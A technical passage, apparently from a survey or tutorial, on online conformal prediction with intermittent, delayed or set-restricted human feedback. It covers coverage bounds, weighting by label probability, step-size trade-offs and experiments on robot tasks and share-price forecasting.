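As under full labels, the threshold can't wander far outside the range from 0 to B, but a single label can now carry it past the end by up to γ(1 − α)/p at the top and γα/p at the bottom. The threshold is therefore never further than B + γ/p from its starting point, and

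| expected miss rate − α | ≤ (B + γ/p) / (γT).

The right-hand side is the same as in Zhao and colleagues, but the left-hand side is now an average over all the ways the labels could have arrived. In the 40-step example, the rare runs without labels are weighted by their probability, and the runs with labels offset them.

Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2025), in *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback*, state the result for the intermittent rule in this form and define the expected miss rate as an average over label arrivals. In their introduction they call the guarantee for their own method deterministic, but their theorem is also about the expected rate. Hou and colleagues also bound the expected miss rate for the intermittent rule, writing the constant as B/γ + 1/p. The proof for the intermittent version of adaptive conformal inference has the same gap and can be repaired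 in the same way.

The one-step argument suits robots because it holds fixed only what happened before the current label arrives, so a label can change what happens next. For example, when a person takes over and moves the sponge, this changes the robot's next observations and may change the expert's next actions. The probability of observing a label can also depend on the robot's current observation and on the past.

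If the step size varies according to a schedule set in advance, the bound becomes

(B + largest γ_t/p_t)/T × [1/γ_1 + |1/γ_2 − 1/γ_1| + … + |1/γ_T − 1/γ_{T−1}|],

with the same bracket as under full labels. In their experiments, Zhao and colleagues scale the step to recent observed errors. Which errors the robot has observed depends on which labels arrived, so the bound itself then has to be averaged over the arrivals.

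Hou and colleagues extend the result to labels that arrive late, as might happen when a person reviews the robot's steps afterwards. The extension requires labels to arrive in the order they were requested, with at most k arriving between one step and the next. For scores between 0 and 1, the constant grows from 1/γ + 1/p to k − 1 + 1/γ + k/p. This constant is still divided by T, so late labels slow convergence but don't prevent it.

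### What holds in a single run

Runs can differ widely even when the expected miss rate is 10%. For example, half of them could have no misses and the other half a miss rate of 20%. The owner of one robot sees only one run and will want to know the miss rate for that run.

One part of the guarantee does hold in every run. With constant γ and p, the threshold moves only on labelled steps, so its total movement is γ/p times the sum of err_t − α over those steps. That movement can't exceed B + γ/p. Hence

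| sum of (err_t − α) over labelled steps | ≤ pB/γ + 1.

For B = 50 mm, γ = 3 mm and p = 0.2, the right-hand side is 4.3. If 200 labels arrive, the miss rate on those steps is within 2.2 percentage points of the target, however the expert behaves and whichever steps the labels come from. But the bound covers only the labelled steps. In a run without labels, the sum is zero, so the inequality holds but places no limit on the miss rate.

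To get from the labelled steps to all steps, split the total into two parts:

sum of (err_t − α) = sum of (obs_t/p_t)(err_t − α) + sum of (1 − obs_t/p_t)(err_t − α).

The first part on the right is the threshold's total movement divided by γ, so its absolute value is at most B/γ + 1/p in every run. The second part is the error from using the labelled steps to represent all steps. Each of its terms has mean zero given everything that happened earlier, because obs_t/p_t has mean one, so their running total is a martingale.

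No term in the second part is larger than 1/p, so the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality implies that the total after T steps is very unlikely to exceed a few times √T/p. When divided by T, both parts approach zero as the run gets longer. The realized miss rate therefore converges to α with probability one, although in an unlucky run of any fixed length it can still be far from α.

The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/T with full labels, but more slowly with intermittent ones, because the random selection of labelled steps adds an error proportional to 1/√T. *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction* (Xi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) finds the same slower rate in a related problem, in which every label arrives but some are wrong. It assumes that a known share of the labels has been replaced by random ones and corrects the update so that it is right on average. It bounds the expected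 and the realized miss rates separately, using the same inequality.

A correction that is right only on average can work well in actual runs. In an experiment on ImageNet photographs, with 15% of the labels randomized and a shrinking step size, the uncorrected method's coverage was 8.4 percentage points from the 90% target, and its prediction sets contained 171 classes on average. With the correction, coverage was 0.2 points from the target and the sets averaged 13 classes.

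With intermittent labels, convergence depends on the robot knowing p_t and on p_t staying above some positive floor. The second condition may not hold in practice, because people intervene less as a policy improves. If p_t falls so quickly that the expected number of labels over an endless run is finite, the labels are certain to stop eventually, and the threshold then stays at its last value even if the expert later changes.

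### Constant observation probability

If p_t is the same at every step, the weighting has no effect other than to change the step size. Dividing γ by 0.1 at every labelled step is the same as choosing a step ten times larger and not dividing. Call the resulting step per label η = γ/p. In terms of η, the bound on the expected miss rate becomes

(B + η) / (η p T),

which is the bound for full labels with the run length T replaced by pT, the expected number of labels. At p = 0.1, a robot needs a run ten times as long for the same guarantee.

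This equivalence explains the benchmark results of Zhao and colleagues. They revealed each price in a series of Amazon share prices to the calibration method with a probability of 10%. The base predictor was an autoregressive model that forecast each price from the previous three. Their step size was a learning rate times the largest error among recent labelled time steps. They compared a weighted rule, which divides this step size by p, with an unweighted rule, which does not. The target coverage was 90%, and they averaged the results over five random patterns of label arrivals.

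| Learning rate | Unweighted: coverage | Unweighted: mean width | Weighted: coverage | Weighted: mean width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.903 | 47.5 | 0.937 | 425.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.876 | 16.9 | 0.903 | 47.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.690 | 9.4 | 0.876 | 16.9 |

The weighted rule at learning rates of 0.01 and 0.1 is identical to the unweighted rule at 0.1 and 1.0, respectively, so each pair has the same coverage and width. The six settings therefore include only four distinct ones, with steps per label of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 times the largest recent error.

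Zhao and colleagues report that weighting raises coverage at small learning rates and produces very wide intervals at large ones. Both effects occur because weighting multiplies the step by ten. At a learning rate of 0.01, the unweighted rule reaches only 69% coverage because its steps are too small for the few labels it gets. It reaches 84.6% when half of the prices are revealed and 87.0% when nine in ten are. At a learning rate of 1.0, the weighted rule raises the threshold after each labelled miss by nine times the largest recent error.

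They repeated the test on Google share prices and on Elec2, a dataset from the Australian electricity market, again with the autoregressive model and 10% of the labels. The table below combines the equivalent settings and adds the longest run of misses, averaged over the five patterns.

| Step per label (× largest recent error) | Google: coverage | Google: mean width | Google: longest run of misses | Elec2: coverage | Elec2: mean width | Elec2: longest run of misses |
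|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.812 | 15.1 | 9.2 | 0.809 | 0.061 | 5.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.910 | 24.3 | 6.0 | 0.897 | 0.091 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 0.925 | 87.8 | 11.4 | 0.918 | 0.120 | 10.4 |
| 10 | 0.949 | 911.5 | 27.8 | 0.908 | 1.867 | 24.8 |

Setting the step for each label to a tenth of the largest recent error gives coverage between 87.6% and 91.0% on all three datasets, with fairly narrow intervals. This is also the usual choice when every label is available. A poor predictor may need larger steps. When a transformer (a type of neural network) forecast the Amazon price, a step of a tenth of the largest recent error gave only 80.8% coverage, while a step equal to that error gave 90.2%.

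Average coverage can hide long runs of misses. On the electricity data, the largest step produced intervals about 20 times as wide as those from a step of a tenth, with nearly the same coverage, yet its longest run of misses was almost 25. The Amazon results show a similar pattern, although two entries for the weighted rule seem to have been swapped, since equivalent settings have different values. The long runs likely occur because large steps can also take the threshold much too low after a series of labelled hits. With full labels, the next miss would correct this at once, but at p = 0.1 the robot waits ten steps on average for a label and may miss on all of them.

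The robot can avoid some of this waiting when the threshold lies outside the range of possible scores, because the outcome is then certain without a label. Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2026) use this certainty in *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* to reject false reports about coverage, and it would also help when reports are missing. If the score is an absolute error and the threshold is below zero, the robot can treat the step as a labelled miss, with p_t = 1, and raise the threshold immediately. If it knows B, it can lower a threshold above B in the same way.

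### Varying observation probability

The weighting matters when some kinds of step are more likely to be labelled than others. Suppose half of the steps in the whiteboard task are approach and half are contact. The person watches closely during contact and labels half of those steps, but only a tenth of the approach steps. Contact then makes up five-sixths of the labelled steps.

Suppose further that the expert has changed only the approach, so all the misses occur there. An unweighted rule settles where 10% of the labelled steps are misses. Only a sixth of the labelled steps are approach steps, so 60% of the approach steps must be misses. That is 30% of all steps, compared with the 10% the user asked for. The weighted rule counts each contact label twice and each approach label ten times, so the overall miss rate settles at 10%, with misses on 20% of the approach steps.

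If all the misses occurred during contact instead, the unweighted rule would settle where 12% of contact steps were misses, or 6% of all steps, so its intervals would be wider than necessary. Ignoring the probabilities can therefore make the robot overconfident or overcautious, depending on where the errors occur.

The general bound for varying steps shows the same failure. The unweighted rule is the weighted rule with γ_t = ηp_t, so its step size changes whenever p_t does. Each switch between p = 0.1 and p = 0.5 adds 8/η to the bracketed term. If the robot keeps alternating between approach and contact, that term grows in proportion to the length of the run, and the bound does not approach zero.

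A robot that asks for help changes its own probability of receiving a label. In the whiteboard experiment, Zhao and colleagues had the robot request a label whenever its interval was wider than a set limit. The observation probability was 1 for these wide intervals and 0.2 for the rest, so a label received with a narrow interval had five times the weight of one received with a wide interval.

Hou and colleagues tested a smoother dependence on width, in a setting without human feedback. A small computer near the user gives approximate solutions to systems of linear equations, with a set of plausible answers around each one. After replying, it can send the problem to a larger computer for the exact solution. It does so with a probability that rises with the size of the set, and the update divides by that probability. The method held its long-run coverage at the 90% target over 5,000 problems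 while sending about 60% of them to the larger computer. Its sets were similar in size to those of a version that sent every problem. Coverage also held when the small computer's budget fell by a factor of 20 partway through and later recovered, because the sets grew while the budget was low.

Large weights make the threshold less steady. A step with a 2% chance of being labelled has a weight of 50, so at γ = 0.1 mm a single labelled miss raises the threshold by 4.5 mm. Capping the weights would limit such jumps, but the steps least likely to be labelled would then count for too little, and coverage would drift from the target.

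Errors in the probabilities also carry over to the weights. If the robot assumes p = 0.2 everywhere and the truth is 0.1 everywhere, the step is half as large as it should be, but the long-run target is unaffected. If its estimate is right for contact but wrong for the approach, some of the unweighted rule's bias returns.

### Adding prior knowledge of the scores

Knowing in advance which thresholds are plausible helps when there are few labels. For example, an engineer may know from earlier tests that the sponge is usually 4 to 8 mm off. Intermittent mirror online conformal prediction (Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds such knowledge into the update using mirror descent, a variant of gradient descent that takes its steps on a transformed scale.

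The user describes the expected scores by a prior distribution between 0 and B. Let F(q) be the share of this distribution at or below q, and let σ be a small positive number. The transformed scale is

G(q) = F(q) + σq,

and the update is

G(q_{t+1}) = G(q_t) + (γ_t/p_t)(err_t − α) obs_t.

The method converts the threshold to the new scale, makes the usual weighted move there and converts back. The threshold moves only a little where the prior puts a lot of probability, because G is steep there, and moves quickly where the prior puts none, because G rises only with slope σ. Without the term σq, the slope in such an implausible region would be zero and a move into it would have no limit.

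For instance, let the prior be spread evenly between 4 and 8 mm, with σ = 0.05 per millimetre, γ = 0.03 and p = 0.2. A labelled miss adds 0.135 on the transformed scale. Between 4 and 8 mm, G has a slope of 0.3 per millimetre, so the threshold rises by 0.45 mm, as in the earlier example. Above 8 mm, the slope is 0.05 per millimetre, so the threshold rises by 2.7 mm. If the expert starts holding the sponge far to one side, raising the threshold from 6.3 to 30 mm takes 12 labelled misses, or about 60 steps. At a constant 0.45 mm per labelled miss, it would take 53 labelled misses, or about 265 steps.

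A wrong prior makes the intervals less steady. If the right threshold were 15 mm, it would lie in the region where the method moves fast, and the threshold would swing by several millimetres around it. But the prior does not need to be right for the coverage guarantee to hold. Because G always increases, a score exceeds the threshold exactly when the transformed score exceeds the transformed threshold. The method is therefore the same as intermittent quantile tracking applied to the transformed scores, much as adaptive conformal inference is quantile tracking on another score. The transformed scores span a range of 1 + σB, so the repaired argument gives

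| expected miss rate − α | ≤ (1 + σB + γ/p) / (γT)

for a constant step, whatever the shape of the prior. Wang and colleagues prove a looser bound that also depends on the largest and smallest slopes of G. In the example with B = 50 mm, theirs is about four times as large.

The method combines this guarantee with low regret. With steps that shrink in proportion to 1/√t, the expected miss rate approaches the target at a rate of 1/√T, and the expected regret grows no faster than √T. An earlier Bayesian method also uses a prior but chooses each threshold by weighing the prior against the losses on all past scores. It must store every score and solve an optimization problem at each step, and it has no guarantee of long-run coverage.

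Wang and colleagues tested the methods on locating a device indoors from the strength of the radio signals it receives from 520 access points. A small neural network predicted the device's longitude, and each method put an interval around the prediction. The training data contained 1,000 samples from the first building, 2,000 from the second and 8,000 from the third, so they expected the predictions to be least accurate in the first. They set the probability of observing a label to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 respectively, to give the most labels to the building with the least training data. The test sequence had 2,400 steps, each equally likely to come from any of the three buildings, so about 720 labels would arrive.

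At a target miss rate of 10%, the mirror method's miss rate converged to the target. An intermittent version of the Bayesian method, which divided each observed loss by its observation probability, had a miss rate that ended above 10%. The mirror method also had a lower total quantile loss than the intermittent rule without a prior. Wang and colleagues tried a triangular prior and a bell-shaped prior, both peaking at a score of 0.1.

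All the methods in this comparison used the weighting, so the experiment measures only the benefit of the prior. The weights should still matter here, because the labels come disproportionately from the first building. If the predictions there are indeed the least accurate, an unweighted rule would make the intervals too wide overall. Weighting corrects this, but the third building supplies only about 80 labels, and each of them moves the threshold five times as far on the transformed scale as a label from the first.

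## What a short run with few labels can achieve

Many robot tasks end after a few hundred steps, so the guarantee has to be useful at that length. For a constant step size γ and observation probability p, the bound on the expected miss rate is

| expected miss rate − α | ≤ B/(γT) + 1/(pT).

Wang and Simeone (2026) give it in this form in *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* and extend it from misses to other losses, such as the share of a tumour's pixels that a prediction set leaves out.

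With B = 50 mm, γ = 5 mm and p = 0.2, the bound after 100 steps is 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15, so for a 10% target the expected miss rate could be from 0 to 25%. After 1,000 steps the bound is 0.015, and the range narrows to 8.5% to 11.5%.

The term B/(γT) accounts for the misses made while finding the right threshold. The expected number of misses beyond the target equals the threshold's average rise divided by γ. With γ = 5 mm, raising the threshold across its whole 50 mm range therefore takes ten extra misses, which is 10% of a 100-step run but only 1% of a 1,000-step run. The term 1/(pT) is one divided by the expected number of labels, so with 20 expected labels it is five percentage points, whatever the value of γ. It is there because a single label can move the threshold past the end of its range.

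Dividing a step size of 5 mm by p gives 25 mm per label, so a labelled miss raises the threshold by 22.5 mm, almost half the range. At γ = 0.1 mm, the value in several earlier examples, the bound after 100 steps is about 5, or 500 percentage points, which is too large to guarantee anything. The bound takes about 3,400 steps to fall to 0.15.

The range after 100 steps also depends on the starting threshold. From 6.3 mm, the threshold can rise a long way but has little room to fall, so the range is actually 8.2% to 23.2%. From 30 mm, it is 3.5% to 18.5%. A rough estimate of the error size therefore helps even if the robot uses it only to choose the starting threshold. The mirror method of Wang and colleagues uses such an estimate in every update.

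### Starting again in every episode

Zhao and colleagues reset the threshold at the start of each episode. In their simulation, an episode is two attempts at moving a cup, each at most 100 steps long, so they reset the threshold after at most 200 steps. They acknowledge that robot deployments are finite, and that the gap between the actual and the desired miss rate may be large when a run is short and feedback is infrequent.

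If the robot resets its threshold at the start of each episode, running more episodes doesn't improve the guarantee. The bound is 0.15 for each 100-step episode and also for the average over ten of them. A single run of 1,000 steps has a bound of 0.015. Suppose the expert always holds the sponge 30 mm from the robot's proposal, and every episode starts at 6.3 mm with γ = 5 mm and p = 0.2. The expected miss rate is 16.7% in every episode, because the robot has to raise the threshold again each time. If it carried the threshold over between episodes, the expected miss rate over 1,000 steps would be 10.7%.

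One reason to reset the threshold between episodes is that the robot retrains its policy then, so the old threshold was tuned to an old policy. The bound would still hold after retraining if the threshold carried over, because it requires no assumption about how the scores change. But the intervals might then start out too wide. With these settings, lowering the threshold from 30 to 6.3 mm takes ten labelled hits, or about 50 steps.

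### Reaction time after an expert shift

At p = 0.2, the first label after a shift takes five steps to arrive on average, but about 11% of the time no label arrives in the first ten steps.

Suppose the threshold has to rise by 0.05, measured as a fraction of B, and γ is 0.01. Under the weighted rule, each labelled miss raises the threshold by 0.045, so the robot needs two, which takes about ten steps. Without the weighting, each labelled miss adds only 0.009, so the robot needs six, which takes about 30 steps. If every step is a miss until the threshold has risen enough, even ten steps use up all the misses that a 10% target allows in a 100-step episode.

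For a larger shift, the delay depends heavily on the step size. The table shows how long the weighted rule takes to raise the threshold from 6.3 to 30 mm, with p = 0.2 and B = 50 mm.

| γ | Rise per labelled miss | Labelled misses needed | Average wait | Bound after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 mm | 0.45 mm | 53 | 265 steps | no guarantee |
| 0.5 mm | 2.25 mm | 11 | 55 steps | no guarantee |
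| 1 mm | 4.5 mm | 6 | 30 steps | 55 points |
| 5 mm | 22.5 mm | 2 | 10 steps | 15 points |

At γ = 5 mm, the robot reacts quickly, but its intervals become unstable. The second labelled miss raises the threshold to 51.3 mm, where the interval contains every possible action. Nine labelled hits then lower it to 28.8 mm, and the next labelled miss raises it to 51.3 mm again. The threshold averages 40 mm, a third more than the expert's actions require.

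The share-price benchmarks of Zhao and colleagues show both problems. In one, a transformer forecast Google's share price and one price in ten was revealed. When the step per label was a hundredth of the largest recent error, coverage was only 23%, and the longest run of misses averaged 873 time steps. A step equal to the largest recent error gave 91% coverage and a longest run of 23. A step of ten times that error raised coverage only to 93% and made the average interval almost seven times as wide.

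More frequent labels help in a way that a larger step can't. With the simpler autoregressive forecaster and a step equal to the largest recent error, raising the share of revealed prices from 10% to 50% and then 90% cut the longest run of misses from 11.4 to 5.2 and then 2.8, and also narrowed the intervals.

A large step size makes the intervals worse when the error distribution is not changing. In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, El Halabi and Brandt (2026) simulated independent, normally distributed errors and scored the intervals by their width plus a penalty for each label that fell outside, proportional to its distance from the interval. Raising the step size of adaptive conformal inference from 0.001 to 0.128 made this score about 7% worse and did not improve coverage.

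### What twenty labels reveal about the miss rate

A user can estimate the miss rate directly by counting misses among the labels, but 20 labels give only a rough estimate. Suppose the interval's width is fixed and the labels arrive at random steps. If the true miss rate is 10%, the expected count is two misses, with a standard deviation of 1.3. If it is 20%, the expected count is four, with a standard deviation of 1.8. Three misses are about equally likely in both cases (19% and 21%), and two or fewer occur about one time in five when the true rate is 20%. After two misses in 20 labels, the usual exact 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from 1% to 32%.

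100 labels are enough to tell the two rates apart fairly well. A cut-off at 15 misses gives the wrong answer only about 7% or 8% of the time, whichever rate is the true one. At p = 0.2, however, collecting 100 labels takes 500 steps, and the interval must stay unchanged throughout.

The count of labelled misses is even less informative if the threshold is adapting. Tu and Giesecke (2026) point out in *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* that under adaptive conformal inference, the final error level determines the exact miss rate on the labelled steps. The same holds for quantile tracking with a constant step per label. For example, with a 10% target and a step of 25 mm, if the threshold starts at 6.3 mm and ends at 31.3 mm after 20 labels, exactly three of those labels were misses. Because the update pushes the labelled miss rate towards the target, a rate near 10%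 on those steps is weak evidence that the intervals suit the other steps.

Tu and Giesecke make up for scarce labels by using errors from similar targets. Before each prediction for a target, such as one company's share price, their method receives the current errors for many similar targets and gives more weight to those whose past inputs resemble the target's. A second component adapts the error level whenever the target's own outcome arrives. They measured coverage on the worst-covered tenth of targets. In simulations with 60 labelled rounds, similarity weighting alone gave 78% to 88%, depending on the difficulty, and adaptation alone gave 73% to 83%. On hourly share prices, with about 100 labels in 500 rounds, adaptation did better, with 81% against 77% for weighting.

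The two datasets differ, so these results don't establish how many labels adaptation needs. The step size of 0.01 also made adaptation slow, since a labelled miss lowered the error level by only 0.009. But combining the two components gave the best coverage on the worst-covered targets in every dataset tested. Robots in a fleet doing the same task could use one another's labels in a similar way, if their experts behave alike.

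### Labels that come in runs

Because neighbouring steps carry much the same information, 20 labels from one stretch of steering are worth less than 20 labels from different parts of a run. Suppose that whether one step of a takeover is a miss has a correlation of ρ with whether another step of the same takeover is. For estimating the miss rate, m labels from one takeover are then worth

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

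independent labels. With 16 steps per takeover, as on the whiteboard, and ρ = 0.5, each takeover is worth about 1.9 independent labels.

Labeling in runs also lengthens the wait for the first label after a shift. Suppose the person still labels a fifth of all steps, but in takeovers of 16 steps each, with an average of 64 unlabeled steps between them. If the takeovers start at random, the first label after a shift between two of them comes after 65 steps on average, compared with five when single labels arrive at random.

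The weighting has to change as well, because the proof requires the probability of a label given everything that has happened so far. That probability is 1 in 65 between takeovers and 1 during a takeover, so a rule that always uses the average, 0.2, has the wrong probability at every step.

For example, the expert might shift 32 steps before the next takeover, so 32 misses go unlabelled. If the threshold starts at 6.3 mm and the expert is now at 30 mm, with γ = 5 mm and p = 0.2, the threshold goes through the same cycle as before. The takeover's 16 labels then contain three misses (the 1st, 2nd and 12th) and 13 hits. Each label has a weight of five, so the three labelled misses count as 15, although 35 occurred.

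With the correct probabilities, the first labelled miss has a weight of 65, which makes up for the unlabelled steps on average. But this weight also raises the threshold by almost 300 mm, and the bound for 100 steps becomes 0.10 + 0.65 = 0.75. The guarantee depends more on the number of takeovers than on the number of labels.

Spreading the labels out would help the calibration but burden the person. By the measure used in ThriftyDAgger, with ten steps lost in each switch, 20 separate one-step labels take 220 steps of the person's time, compared with 40 steps for the same 20 labels in two takeovers.

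### Labels that arrive late

A person may also label steps afterwards, for instance by reviewing a recording. El Halabi and Brandt study a delay of this kind in adaptive conformal inference for forecasts made τ steps ahead, where the outcome of each forecast is known only τ steps later. Their update is

α_{t+τ} = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

and τ = 1 gives the ordinary method. With τ = 5, the level at step 6 depends only on the level and the outcome at step 1, the level at step 11 only on those at step 6, and so on. The delayed update therefore splits into five separate sequences that take turns, and each one is an ordinary update without any delay.

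The standard proof applies to each of the τ interleaved sequences, but each has only T/τ steps. If all the sequences start at the same level, the combined bound is τ times as large as the ordinary one. With γ = 0.005 and a starting level of 0.1, the bound after 1,000 steps is 18 percentage points without a delay and 90 points with τ = 5. Skalse and colleagues also run interleaved copies of their method to handle delays. The shortfall in their coverage guarantee shrinks only with the cube root of the run length, so splitting a run among eight copies doubles the shortfall.

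Interleaving isn't the only option. Wang and Simeone analyse a single shared threshold that changes whenever a label comes in, however old the label is. If every label arrives within τ steps, their bound for the shared threshold is

B/(γT) + τ/T.

The delay now affects only the smaller term. With B = 50 mm, γ = 5 mm, T = 1,000 and τ = 10, the bound is 2 percentage points, compared with 11 for ten interleaved thresholds. The interleaved bound is larger because each threshold has to reach the right value separately.

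The shared threshold can overshoot when feedback is delayed, a weakness that this bound doesn't show. In their work on sequential loss minimization, Wang and colleagues note that this can happen because the method issues several more predictions before the effect of an update becomes visible. Suppose the expert moves to 30 mm while the threshold is steady at 6.3 mm, with the same settings and a label for every step. The first label from after the shift affects step 11, and by step 16 six misses have raised the threshold to 33.3 mm. By then there have been 15 misses, and nine of their labels haven't arrived yet. Those nine labels raise the threshold to 73.8 mm, and it takes nearly 90 hits to bring it back below 30 mm. Ten interleaved thresholds wouldn't overshoot, but each would need six misses of its own, or 60 in total.

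Some labels may arrive late and others never, for example if a reviewer can queue only a few recordings. Wang and Simeone model this with a limit K on the number of pending labels. Their method randomly chooses which steps to track and for how long, and divides each update by the probability of having tracked the step long enough for its label to arrive. If labels take at most d steps to arrive, the part of the bound that depends on the delay shrinks in proportion to (d/T)^(K/(K+1)).

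A limit of about ln(T/d) pending labels is enough to match the rate achieved without a limit. For d = 10 and T = 1,000, that is about five pending labels instead of 11. However, the constants are large. With K = 1, this part of the bound is still 64 percentage points after 1,000 steps, so the result is more useful for long deployments than for a single episode.

A late label is more useful the longer the errors stay similar. El Halabi and Brandt simulated runs of 7,000 steps with label delays of 1 to 40 steps. In one set of runs, each error was a fixed fraction φ of the previous one plus fresh noise. They defined the memory as the number of steps after which the correlation between errors falls to 37%, which is about 2 for φ = 0.6 and 19.5 for φ = 0.95. A label that arrives ten steps late is therefore still useful when φ = 0.95 but of little use when φ = 0.6.

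They compared how well the delay alone and the delay divided by the memory explained the quality of the intervals. The ratio reduced the scatter between processes with different memories by 79%. The reduction was 46% when the errors persisted in size but not direction, and between 9% and 27% when the errors switched at random between two regimes. The ratio is therefore a good guide mainly when the errors themselves drift slowly, as they would if the sponge gradually moved off course.

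For slowly drifting errors, the results changed when the label delay was about as long as the errors' memory. With shorter delays, large steps worked best and the intervals scored better than for independent errors of the same variance, although for the longest memory, part of this gain came from coverage falling to between 83% and 86%. With longer delays, the advantage disappeared and the best step size dropped sharply, often to the smallest one tested. Reacting strongly to a robot's labels only adds noise if they arrive after the errors they describe have faded.

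After an abrupt change, the delay affected recovery time less than one might expect. When the average error jumped by four standard deviations, coverage over the last 100 steps took 102 steps to return to 89% with τ = 1, 131 with τ = 5 and 114 with τ = 40. Coverage generally dropped further with longer delays, but El Halabi and Brandt chose the step size separately for each delay, and larger step sizes at the longest delays partly offset the delay. Averaging coverage over 100 steps also hides differences between delays, because a burst of misses stays in the average for 100 steps. Every label in these simulations eventually arrived, so a robot that receives only one label in five would probably take longer to recover.

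## When the person's feedback depends on the robot's mistakes

The weighted update works only if a label's arrival is independent of whether the interval missed, given all the information available to the robot beforehand. The robot must also have access to the probability of a label, which must be above zero at every step.

Zhao and colleagues' whiteboard experiment has this independence by design, because its prompts were random. They also assume that the person answers every request, and they did not test a supervisor who decides when to step in.

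Such a supervisor usually steps in after seeing something go wrong, as in HG-DAgger, so the labelled steps have larger errors than the rest. If the person only watches more closely during contact, the robot can detect contact in its camera images and weight those steps differently. But after the switch to zigzags, a step the person corrects and one they let pass can look the same in the images. They differ only in the size of the error, which the robot can't measure without the label, so no weight based on its observations can correct for the difference.

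### Labels that favour misses or hits

Suppose the robot assumes a constant p and has a target miss rate of α = 0.1. Its threshold settles where 10% of the labelled steps are misses. If the person labels a share a of the misses and a share b of the hits, the true miss rate m satisfies

ma / [ma + (1 − m)b] = α,

which rearranges to

m / (1 − m) = [α / (1 − α)] × (b / a).

The true odds of a miss are therefore the target odds, 1 to 9, multiplied by b/a. If the person responds to 50% of misses and 5% of hits, the odds become 1 to 90. If the person responds to 5% of misses and 50% of hits, they become 10 to 9.

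| Misses labelled | Hits labelled | Steps labelled | Miss rate on labelled steps | True miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 5% | 5.5% | 10% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 50% | 26% | 10% | 53% |

A true miss rate of 1.1% may mean that the intervals are far too wide. Suppose 95% of the errors are below 6 mm and the other 5% are 30 mm. A threshold of 6 mm is enough for 90% coverage, but the threshold rises to about 30 mm because the person keeps reporting the rare large errors and seldom confirms the small ones. If the person never confirms a hit, every label raises the threshold.

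People also react to the error they see, which may not correspond to a miss. If someone takes over only when the sponge is more than 20 mm off course, the resulting labels have scores above 20 mm, so the threshold can't settle below 20 mm even if most errors are 2 mm.

The opposite pattern is more dangerous, and could arise if a remote operator confirms routine actions with a button but is too busy to respond at difficult moments. More than half of the intervals then miss the true value, even though they look perfectly calibrated on the labelled data. Having many labels doesn't rule this out, since this operator labels almost five times as many steps as the one whose robot is overcautious.

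The guarantee can't cover steps that can never get a label. Suppose the robot's arm blocks the person's view on 20% of steps. Even if the miss rate on the other steps is exactly 10%, the overall rate could be anywhere from 8%, if none of the hidden steps are misses, to 28%, if all of them are. More labels from the visible steps don't narrow this range.

### Labels that appear only inside the prediction set

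A robot might show a person several candidate grasps and ask which one is right. If the right grasp isn't among them, the person can say so but may have no way to show the robot the correct one. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2024) study this kind of feedback in *Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback*. Their main example is a search tool whose user either picks the right document from a list or reports that it is missing.

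The sets shrink if the robot ignores the missing labels. Suppose errors are spread evenly between 0 and 50 mm, and the robot repeatedly sets its threshold to cover 90% of the latest batch of visible errors. The first threshold is 45 mm. The next batch contains only errors below 45 mm, so the second threshold is 40.5 mm. After seven rounds the threshold is 24 mm, and fewer than half of all errors fall below it.

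The algorithm of Ge and colleagues starts with a set that contains every label and only narrows it. After a hit, it records the label's score. After a miss, the feedback shows only that the score was above the threshold, so the algorithm records the threshold. This substitution does no harm while the threshold is at or above its ideal value, because the algorithm only needs to count how many scores lie above that ideal value. It then chooses the lowest threshold at which the estimated miss rate plus a safety margin is at most α. At step t of a run of T steps, the margin is √(ln T / t).

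The guarantee applies to independent draws from one distribution. With probability at least 1 − 2/T, the threshold never falls below its ideal value, so every set in the run has at least a 90% chance of containing its label. This is stronger than a guarantee of long-run average coverage. The gap between the total loss and that of the ideal threshold grows roughly as √T, provided the loss varies smoothly with the miss rate. Set size, used as the loss, doesn't meet this condition.

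The safety margin makes the algorithm slow to start. With α = 0.1 and T = 10,000, the margin alone exceeds 10 percentage points for the first 921 steps, so the algorithm returns every label during those steps. In a run of fewer than about 650 steps, it never rules out any label. The algorithm also can't recover when the expert's behavior shifts. If the threshold has narrowed to 8 mm and the expert moves 30 mm to one side, every later step is a miss and the threshold stays at 8 mm.

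Ge and colleagues tested the algorithm in runs of 10,000 steps on three tasks: classifying photographs, finding the passage that answers a question, and setting the lowest acceptable price in an auction. The algorithm kept coverage at or above 90% on all three. Coverage fell below 90% on every task for a version without the safety margin and for adaptive conformal inference when it added scores to its list only after hits. Adaptive conformal inference may have fallen short because its list ended at the largest visible score, so it couldn't produce the all-inclusive sets its guarantee depends on, or because its step size was small.

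Quantile tracking with a shrinking step also reached the target in these tests, though more slowly. The missing labels did not affect it because its update depends only on whether the set missed the correct label. Gollapudi, Kollias and colleagues use the same property in *Efficient Online Conformal Selection with Limited Feedback* (2026) to choose low-cost sets, for example when a ride-sharing company decides which drivers to notify of a request. The company learns only whether one of the notified drivers took the job and what the notifications cost.

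The method keeps a running number that rises after a failure and falls after a success, and uses it as the weight of success relative to cost. When the number reaches the top of its range, the method notifies everyone, and at the bottom it notifies no one. These extreme choices ensure that long-run coverage holds on every sequence. Many earlier methods would instead cut the number off at the ends of its range, which would erase part of the running total, so the intermediate terms in the coverage proof would no longer cancel. If the requests are independent draws, the method's average cost also approaches that of the best policy.

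*Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-Bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (Yang, Kim and Park, 2026) studies the case where the true label is revealed only if the prediction set contains it, without assuming independent data. It treats the choice among K fixed thresholds like a choice among slot machines with unknown payouts. At each step, the method draws a threshold at random, favouring those that have done well so far. If the resulting set contains the label, the method can use it to work out which of the K thresholds would have missed. If the set misses the label, every lower threshold would have missed it too, and the method fills in an assumed loss for the higher ones.

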